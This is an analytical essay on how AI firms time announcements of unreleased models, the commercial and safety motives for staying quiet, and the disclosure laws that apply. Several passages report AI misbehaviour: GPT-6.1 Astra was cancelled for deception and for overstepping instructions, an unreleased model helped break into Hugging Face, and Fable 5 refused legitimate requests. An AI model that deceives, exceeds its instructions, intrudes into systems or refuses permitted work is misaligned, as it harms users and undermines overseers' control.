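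Expected price cuts can also make customers wait, but only for work they can put off. A business that uses a model every day loses nothing by paying today's price until the cut comes. A business with one big job can save money by waiting, like the laptop buyer. If converting an old program costs $40,000 with today's model and will cost $30,000 with the next one, and each month of delay costs $4,000, waiting saves money if the next model arrives in less than two and a half months.

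Customers can't count on a price cut, though. Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But in April both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised prices. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6 but split the same text into more tokens, the small chunks that customers pay for.

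### Contracts that include the next model

Advance news of a stronger model can increase a vendor's sales when customers are choosing a vendor for a whole year. Suppose vendors A and B both charge $80 a month. A's model is worth $100 a month to a business and B's is worth $105, so the business would gain $240 over the year from A and $300 from B, and would choose B. But if A announces before the business signs that its contract will include a model worth $130 a month, released in three months at no extra charge, the business would gain $510 from A and would choose A instead.

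The business could do slightly better by renting from B for three months and then moving to A, which would gain it $525. But this plan is better only if moving costs less than $15.

If A's contract covers only the current model, the announcement makes the contract harder to sell. The business would gain $240 from a year tied to the old model and $510 from renting by the month and upgrading, so it would refuse the contract but still rent.

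In practice, contracts commit customers to less than their length suggests. Willison writes that large companies tend to sign year-long deals, but Anthropic's plan for such companies charges $20 a month per employee and bills usage separately at list price. Willison's use of Anthropic's coding tool over 30 days would have cost about $1,200 at list price. For someone who uses it that much, the fixed fee is under 2% of the bill.

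Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares, warns that much of the company's revenue has no long-term commitment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Usage fees made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, which is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace.

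Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper usage to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long-term contracts. Whether such a contract would make a customer more nervous about the next model depends on the contract's terms. A customer who has committed to spending a certain amount, rather than to using a particular model, can upgrade without breaking the contract.

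A customer who can leave without notice can also pause until a better model comes out, and Anthropic's total revenue would look the same in both cases. The prospectus can't show how often this happens. It has 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that customers might postpone purchases wouldn't show that Anthropic had lost any sales. Parekh adds that OpenAI isn't expected to list its shares until 2027, so investors may have to wait to compare the two companies' filings.

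### The ten weeks before Fable 5

The closest thing to a test of the Osborne effect in AI came in the spring of 2026. For more than ten weeks, Anthropic sold its Opus models while the public knew the company had a much better model.

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. According to the draft, the model scored "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model on sale, in tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already trying it.

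The accidental leak is more useful evidence than a planned announcement because Anthropic didn't choose its date. A company planning an announcement can pick a time when the news will do little harm to sales.

Anthropic formally announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let them fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how long everyone else would have to wait, and early estimates suggested that participants might pay about five times the price of Opus.

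On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and admitted that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. It published a chart in which Opus 4.7 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on several tests but fell short of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. On 28 May Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the same price. This time it also said that all customers would get Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks", as Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* reported.

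The first of these, Fable 5, went on sale on 9 June at twice the price of Opus 4.8. It blocked some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity and usually passed them to Opus 4.8. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly during the wait. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $10 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May, according to *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's own posts give about $9 billion for the end of 2025 and over $30 billion for 6 April, as quoted by a commenter in *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*, a forum thread started by meetpateltech.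 The newsletter Augment Pulse gives $14 billion for February.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth per 30 days since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | about 36% |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | about 54% |
| 5 May or 25 May | over $47 billion | about 59% or 32% |

The last row has two dates because Anthropic said on 28 May only that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Growth since the Mythos announcement had sped up slightly if it passed that mark on 5 May, but had slowed considerably if it did so on 25 May.

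Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If it used the same method in the spring, at most 11 of the 28 days behind the table's April figure came after the leak. The May figure would cover almost entirely the period when Opus customers knew about Mythos.

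Anthropic's ordinary quarterly revenue also grew quickly, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though Fable 5 wasn't on sale for the first ten weeks of that quarter. Anthropic had nothing like the collapse in orders that Adam Osborne described.

A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. If news of Mythos led customers to hold back a tenth of their spending, run-rate revenue would have reached about $52 billion without that news, instead of $47 billion. Growth had been too uneven in the months before to rule this out.

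Higher prices also account for some of the increase. If all of Anthropic's revenue had come from Opus 4.6, and all of those customers had moved to Opus 4.7 for the same work, its revenue would have risen by about 40%. The actual effect was smaller because many customers used other models or paid a fixed subscription. But large companies were also losing their old discounts as they renewed their contracts. Revenue growth therefore overstates how much more people were using Claude.

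Anthropic also could not serve everyone who wanted to use its models. It had told Fortune that its computing infrastructure was stretched, particularly at peak hours. Users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computers to Mythos, but Anthropic denied it. As with Nvidia's chips, customers who held back may have made room for others. In May Anthropic agreed to rent more computers from Elon Musk's xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month, which would have let it sell more whether or not anyone was waiting for Mythos.

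Customers also had less reason to wait for Mythos than for most new products. Until 28 May they didn't know when they could buy it, and they had heard it might cost five times as much as Opus. Someone choosing a model for routine office work in April could reasonably have ignored it. Customers had only 12 days before the launch in which they knew both that it was coming to everyone and roughly when, and Anthropic's published figures don't separate those days from the rest.

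Even a good estimate of total revenue would be a poor way to find customers who waited. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900% by September, which roughly means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. If that rate applied to quarterly revenue, these customers would account for about $12.4 billion of Anthropic's $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue. They had already paid for much of their set-up, so they had little reason to wait. Their increased spending could have hidden a large fall in sign-ups by new customers.

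A better test would compare customers who had reason to wait with customers who didn't. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model, was no substitute for Mythos, so news of Mythos should have had little effect on new customers who wanted Haiku. If Opus sign-ups fell relative to Haiku sign-ups after 26 March, that would suggest people were waiting. The release of Opus 4.7 would complicate the comparison from 16 April, but there would still be three weeks of data from before then. Anthropic presumably has the records to make this comparison.

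### How much work moves to a new model?

Customers who put off buying an older model to wait for a new one should start using the new one soon after it launches. A month after Fable 5 came out, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses used from Anthropic and 11% of their spending with it. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) takes these figures from the August AI index of Ramp, which provides payment cards and financial software to businesses. By these figures, a token from Fable 5 cost almost twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models.

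If most customers had been impatient for a Mythos-class model, they would probably have moved more of their work to it than this. But more customers may have waited than uptake suggests. Some may have held out for Fable 5, seen the price and bought Opus 4.8 instead. Others may have tried Fable 5 and been disappointed. Anthropic updated the model on 1 September in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The withdrawal of two new Anthropic models in June, on the government's orders, probably reduced uptake too.

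OpenAI's customers were more willing to use its top model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens in the same data, even though it was the most expensive of the company's main models.

Tunguz also analysed rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one available that week. The share going to models at or near the top fell from 17.5% in the first 13 weeks to 14.6% in the last 13. In one week of August, 80% of the tokens went to six models, at an average price one-fortieth of Fable 5's.

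The OpenRouter figures count only the most popular models and, as Tunguz acknowledges, leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Developers who compare dozens of models are probably more careful about price than a bank that signs a contract with one vendor. Still, the figures suggest that a lot of AI work doesn't need the best model, and customers who are content with a much weaker one today have little reason to wait for a stronger one.

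The minority who do want the best model may spend a lot. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one or two of them put off a big project, it could cost Anthropic more than if thousands of small firms did the same. But a vendor can spare a few large customers the wait by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with some customers before the leak.

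### Switching to another vendor

Customers who are unhappy with their current model can also switch to another company's. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), even though it had already said publicly that its best model wasn't for sale.

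Customers who can switch easily have less reason to wait, because they can use a competitor's model until the new one arrives. Losing customers this way can hurt the vendor more than a delayed sale, as it did Osborne when dealers turned to its competitors. But early news of a better model could also keep a customer who was about to leave.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Customers weren't waiting for Fable 5, which was already on sale, but some may have held back spending in August because they had heard about OpenAI's Astra. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers several other explanations: customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's data retention terms put some of them off, Astra was impressive once it arrived, and people may use AI less in the summer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been lower whether a customer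 waited for Astra or simply switched to it in September, so growth alone can't show whether customers waited.

### Customers who always expect a better model

AI customers can usually tell that a better model is coming without an announcement. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes a network of social media accounts that search for signs of unreleased models and pass on rumours about them. When some users noticed that Anthropic seemed to be testing a successor to Fable 5, the accounts spread the news and speculated about its release. The accounts are sometimes wrong, but a buyer who follows them will nearly always be expecting a new model.

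The pace of releases supports that expectation. Tunguz finds that the best score on the Artificial Analysis index has risen by three points or more about every three and a half months since November 2025. The business in the first example should wait if a better model is less than five months away. At this pace, a better model is always that close, so a business that followed this rule every time would never start.

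The customer would do better to set up one model and keep it for a while. If the customer skipped every upgrade for a year, it would gain $240 from using the model, or $140 after the set-up cost. Customers who think this way have stopped trying to time their purchases, and news of another model won't change their plans unless that model is much better than the usual upgrade or much cheaper. Mythos was much better but not cheaper, and for most of the spring nobody outside Anthropic knew when they could have it.

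## What have AI companies kept quiet, and for what reasons?

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company kept quiet about a model, but they can often estimate for how long. Developers sometimes reveal when a model finished training or was first tested, and other dates come from leaks.

For each model, the table starts from the earliest date when outsiders can be sure it existed. Entries marked "rumour" rest on anonymous sources. The developer supplied or confirmed the facts in all other entries.

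| Model | Existed by | Developer first disclosed it | Release | Reason given for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 (195 to 225 days later) | Same day | Safety work |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | Same day | 16 April 2025 (117 days later) | Safety testing |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | February 2025, in development (rumour) | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 | Trouble with Chinese chips (rumour) |
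| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | 16 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 (3 days later) | No date given | Still experimental |
| Olympiad version of Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 16 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 (5 days later) | 1 August 2025, to some mathematicians (11 days later) | Takes hours to answer |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 26 March 2026 | Same day, after a leak | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 (75 days later) | Hacking risk |
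| Model 2 (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 (30 days later) | No plan in August | Unclear |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Late July 2026 (rumour) | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (33 days later) | Hacking risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 | Same day, after a newspaper report | Cancelled | Deception and overstepping instructions |

Only GPT-4's entry starts from the end of training, a date OpenAI gave in the model's system card. The others start when a model took a test or came to public notice, so the real gaps are longer. The apparent fall from seven months to one may therefore result from differences in what outsiders could see. The table also omits any model that nobody outside the companies has heard of. The public knows about one of OpenAI's unreleased models only because it helped break into Hugging Face.

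OpenAI first officially disclosed Astra six days before warning about the model's hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) dates the disclosure to Saturday 1 August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already shown the model to politicians and regulators in Washington, according to three unnamed people cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

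The evidence on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is much thinner. In early 2025, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was hurrying to release its R2 model. That August, the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

### The silence before GPT-4

The longest silence in the table also looks the most like an attempt to protect sales. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022, and when it began selling $20-a-month subscriptions in February 2023. When an interviewer asked Altman about GPT-4 in January 2023, he said that people were "begging to be disappointed" and that the model would come out when OpenAI was confident it was safe. Some of the rumours he was answering were absurd, but a listener wouldn't have guessed that GPT-4 was two months from release.

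Still, OpenAI had few sales to protect by keeping GPT-4 quiet. Subscribers got the model on launch day at no extra charge and could cancel at the end of any month, so early news of it would probably have sold more subscriptions than it delayed. The system card also suggests a different motive. OpenAI had asked forecasters how it could launch GPT-4 without speeding up competition between AI developers. They predicted that it would help to wait another six months and to publicise the model less than GPT-3.

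### Results without a release date

Since then, OpenAI has often announced what an unreleased model can do without saying when customers can have it. It announced o3 in December 2024, 15 days after it began selling a $200-a-month plan built around its previous model, o1.

The 2025 mathematics olympiad is an even clearer example. OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5 was coming soon, but that it would not release anything as capable as the olympiad model for some time. Nineteen days after the olympiad announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls "our best AI system yet". Anyone following the news knew that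 OpenAI had a model that was better at mathematics. A company very afraid of the Osborne effect would be unlikely to advertise a stronger model just before launching a weaker one.

Other developers now do this too. Anthropic has reported mathematical advances from an unreleased research version of Claude, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In a newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes an outside startup, Physical Superintelligence, that used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones.

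Announcing a model's proof without a release date could impress investors while giving customers little reason to wait, since they can't tell how soon the model will arrive. But a company that hasn't finished its safety tests may not know the date either.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the new model, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite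 Meet the Bar'*.

This is the best recent candidate for a capability jump that a company hid from paying customers. But companies in most industries normally stay quiet for a few weeks before a launch, and OpenAI would have had good reason not to promise a model that might fail its safety tests.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models inside AI labs weren't that far ahead of what the public could use for free. Three months later, OpenAI previewed o1, which was far better at mathematics than the company's earlier models. Whether Murati's remark was misleading depends on how well o1 was already working in June.

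OpenAI has since published some internal measurements. In November 2026, its chief scientist released figures for log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that scores L gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which works out at 37%, and GPT-4 about 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

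Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI therefore had a model that predicted text measurably better than GPT-6.2, and made that public.

It's hard to convert that gap into months of progress or a difference in usefulness. The same graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI also admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

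The launch dates give a cruder estimate. Astra existed at least 33 days before customers could buy it, and o3 at least 117 days. These dates firmly establish a lead of one to four months for some models, but the lead could easily be longer, because the dates don't show when a model first reached its final level of ability.

The version customers get may also be weaker than the one the company first showed. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, scored the December version of o3 at 76% using limited computing power. The version OpenAI released in April was a different model, and scored 53% at its medium setting.

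### Protecting sales or keeping secrets from rivals?

None of the sources on these launches shows an AI company hiding a capability jump to protect sales of its current model, but that doesn't prove it never happens. A company can safely admit to keeping secrets from competitors, but customers would be angry to learn that it had kept quiet to sell them an ageing product. The best evidence would be internal emails or instructions to sales staff, which outsiders seldom see.

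How secretive a company is with different customers could indicate its motive. A company worried about lost sales would likely be much more secretive with customers whose contracts would tie them to the current model than with those whose contracts include upgrades. A company worried about leaks to rivals would treat both groups alike.

There is much better evidence that companies withhold information to keep it from rivals, and some of it comes from the companies themselves. Pachocki writes that publishing the perplexity figures "took some consideration" because it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites both competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's size or training.

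Google DeepMind delays publication of "strategic" papers about generative AI by six months, according to a 2025 Financial Times report described in *On closed-door AI safety research*. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

A company that keeps quiet because it fears rivals should guard its methods most closely. It should also become more open once a competitor has caught up, because it then has less to give away. A company protecting its sales would still want to hide its next release date.

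Secrecy is only partial, even between rivals. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". The public can't easily tell how binding the agreement is or how much the companies have shared.

More openness might even slow the race between AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three competing labs get through a period of rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. The labs would also slow to that coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. If only one lab held back,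 the race in the model wouldn't slow, because the others would gain as much as before from speeding up. No company is close to this open now. Rivals can learn from Pachocki's figures how good OpenAI's models are at prediction, but not how to build them.

### Safety, computing power and results that might not hold

As with Astra, a company can delay a model for safety without hiding it. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to do more safety tests, as recorded in OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The public already knew about the model, and OpenAI released it less than four weeks later.

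Security can justify keeping some details secret. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI announced that the flaws existed while it was still reporting them to V8's maintainers, but withheld the details. If security is the real reason for silence, a company should be able to publish such details once the flaws are fixed, and it would not have that reason to hide a launch date.

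A shortage of computing power is another plausible reason to hold back a release. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won Google's olympiad gold took hours to work through a problem, so Google gave it to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster version that reached only bronze level. A company short of computers should ration the new model or charge a high price for it, and widen access when more machines arrive. It could still tell customers that the model exists, although they might be annoyed if it promised access it couldn't provide.

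Companies also have good reason to check surprising results before announcing them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the news site tokenfeed, the model had only found solutions that were already published. A few months later, OpenAI used an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had never put online. The company claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

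By August 2026 OpenAI had a much better way to announce a result, publishing Astra's ten mathematical solutions with proofs that a computer can check line by line. A company that is silent only because it is unsure of a result should announce it soon after such a check, so one that still says nothing must have another reason.

### Avoiding awkward questions

Some researchers describe pressure to keep quiet about problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme AI risks. Leo Gao, who worked there when *On closed-door AI safety research* appeared, said OpenAI published most of its relevant work, but admitted he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. A former policy researcher at the company said research that identified a problem was much harder to publish if it didn't offer a solution. These are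 a few people's experiences, and they concern research papers more than product launches.

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways companies can distort what people know about risk. They can influence which research happens, control who sees it, shape how much people trust it, and avoid acknowledging what it implies. Before a capability jump, for example, a company could influence research by not running a test whose result it would have to act on, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding the score.

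Ezell and Bucknall consider remedies including protecting whistleblowers, limiting confidentiality and having outsiders assess the risks. Rules that cover only publication would still let a company avoid testing.

Who a company tells first can help show whether it wants to avoid scrutiny or protect sales. A company avoiding scrutiny would rather tell trusted customers than officials, while one protecting sales would rather tell officials, provided they kept the news confidential. If Altman did show Astra to regulators before confirming it publicly, OpenAI wasn't trying to hide the model from Washington, though it may have wanted to make a good first impression there.

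### Why announce an unreleased model?

Companies also gain from announcing advances. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous geometry problem, days before the company was expected to file for a share sale, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. OpenAI may have timed the announcement to attract investors, though it later postponed the sale. It may also have announced the result then because its mathematicians had just finished checking the proof.

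Impressive results may help companies recruit, since many researchers want to work on the best models and get credit for their work. A former Google DeepMind scientist complained to the Financial Times that the company now cared more about products than about sharing research for the public good. Secrecy can drive such people away, but there is little evidence on how often this happens.

Announcing a model early can also keep customers who might otherwise leave. OpenAI called Astra its "next major model family" a month before anyone could buy it. To test whether this motivates companies, a researcher could check whether they announce unreleased models more often just after a rival's launch.

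Announcements can influence policy too. Altman reportedly showed Astra to officials the same week the White House was trying to finish its framework for testing new models. In a later statement of its policy aims, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Such proposals sound more urgent coming from a company that has just shown officials a very powerful model.

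### Are the warnings advertising?

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 of using fear of AI to build hype before they sold shares. IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) also reports that Burry thinks such warnings could benefit established companies. A warning about a dangerous model advertises it, and small competitors might find strict rules harder to follow.

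Some of Anthropic's investors seem to disagree about whether fear is good for business. Some wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI doom, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. None of these investors is neutral, but it would be odd for any of them to want fewer warnings if warnings were reliably good advertising.

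Besides issuing warnings, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face break-in and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The main pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. Anthropic was insisting at the time that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so OpenAI risked falling behind its main rival while both were preparing to sell shares.

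That makes the warning more believable than words alone, but two weeks may be a small sacrifice for a company of OpenAI's size. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month, and for an embarrassing reason. It also confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper had reported it, whereas a company seeking publicity would probably have announced it first.

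Burry's accusation is hardest to dismiss for predictions about future models, which nobody can check yet. It is much less convincing for a mathematical proof that anyone can verify or a software flaw that the software's maintainers can reproduce. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks ignoring them would be foolish. This seems right, since a warning can be true even if the company profits from it.

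Rival companies have even more reason than the public to be suspicious of a warning, because whoever issued it could benefit if it persuades them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses two labs that each have private evidence about a danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold for acting on the danger and fail to act jointly even when warnings are compelling.

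Exaggeration makes this worse. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real and will slow down only if its estimate rises above 50%. Its rival always warns when the danger is real, but also warns half the time when it isn't. A warning then raises the lab's estimate to only 33%, and the lab carries on. If the rival gave false warnings only 5% of the time, the same warning would raise the estimate to 83%, and the lab would slow down.

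In the model, a lab can also undermine trust by selectively sharing evidence to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This puts a company with a large lead at a disadvantage, because its competitors may be least able to check its warning when it has discovered something they have never seen.

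## What must AI developers disclose today, to whom and when?

OpenAI warned the public about Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before launch, and no AI law required a warning that early. The binding rules apply when a company trains a model with enough computing power, assesses certain dangers or releases the model. None applies simply because a new model is much better than the ones on sale.

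Four sets of rules matter most to American developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act covers models sold in the European Union, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply with it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show some models to the federal government before release.

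| Rule | Trigger | Who learns | When | Confidential? | Binding? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially changed frontier model | The public | By the day of deployment | No, but companies may redact | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes | Yes | $1 million per violation |
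| RAISE Act | Mostly as in California | The public and New York State | Mostly as in California, from 2027 | In part | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will | Mostly, but the Commission lists such models | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
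| EU Code of Practice, model report | Putting the model on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | By release, with a short extension possible | Mostly | Only on companies that sign | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's decision to take part | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes | No | None |

### California's report on release day

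SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

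A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

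This leaves out most of what customers care about. A model that suddenly became far better at legal research would pose no catastrophic risk, so its developer wouldn't have to disclose the improvement, even on launch day. The law doesn't require benchmark scores either. OpenAI published its comparisons of Sol and Astra because it chose to, or because customers expect them.

Companies may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than the rules under which drug companies wrote press releases about FDA rejections, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

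SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A salesperson who falsely told a customer that no better model was coming soon would not usually break this rule, because the lie would not be about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it. A company that promised in its framework to announce every model that reached its highest risk level would therefore be legally required to do so. But it doesn't have to make that promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

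### What California learns about internal models

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

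California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. It is the only binding American rule in force through which a government can learn how dangerous a model is before release. But the state may receive a summary months after staff start using the model, and the developer decides what its assessments examine. By itself, SB 53 would have required only one of these summaries for Anthropic's Model 2.

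The state may also learn of an unreleased model through an incident report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers without causing injury or catastrophic harm, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified.

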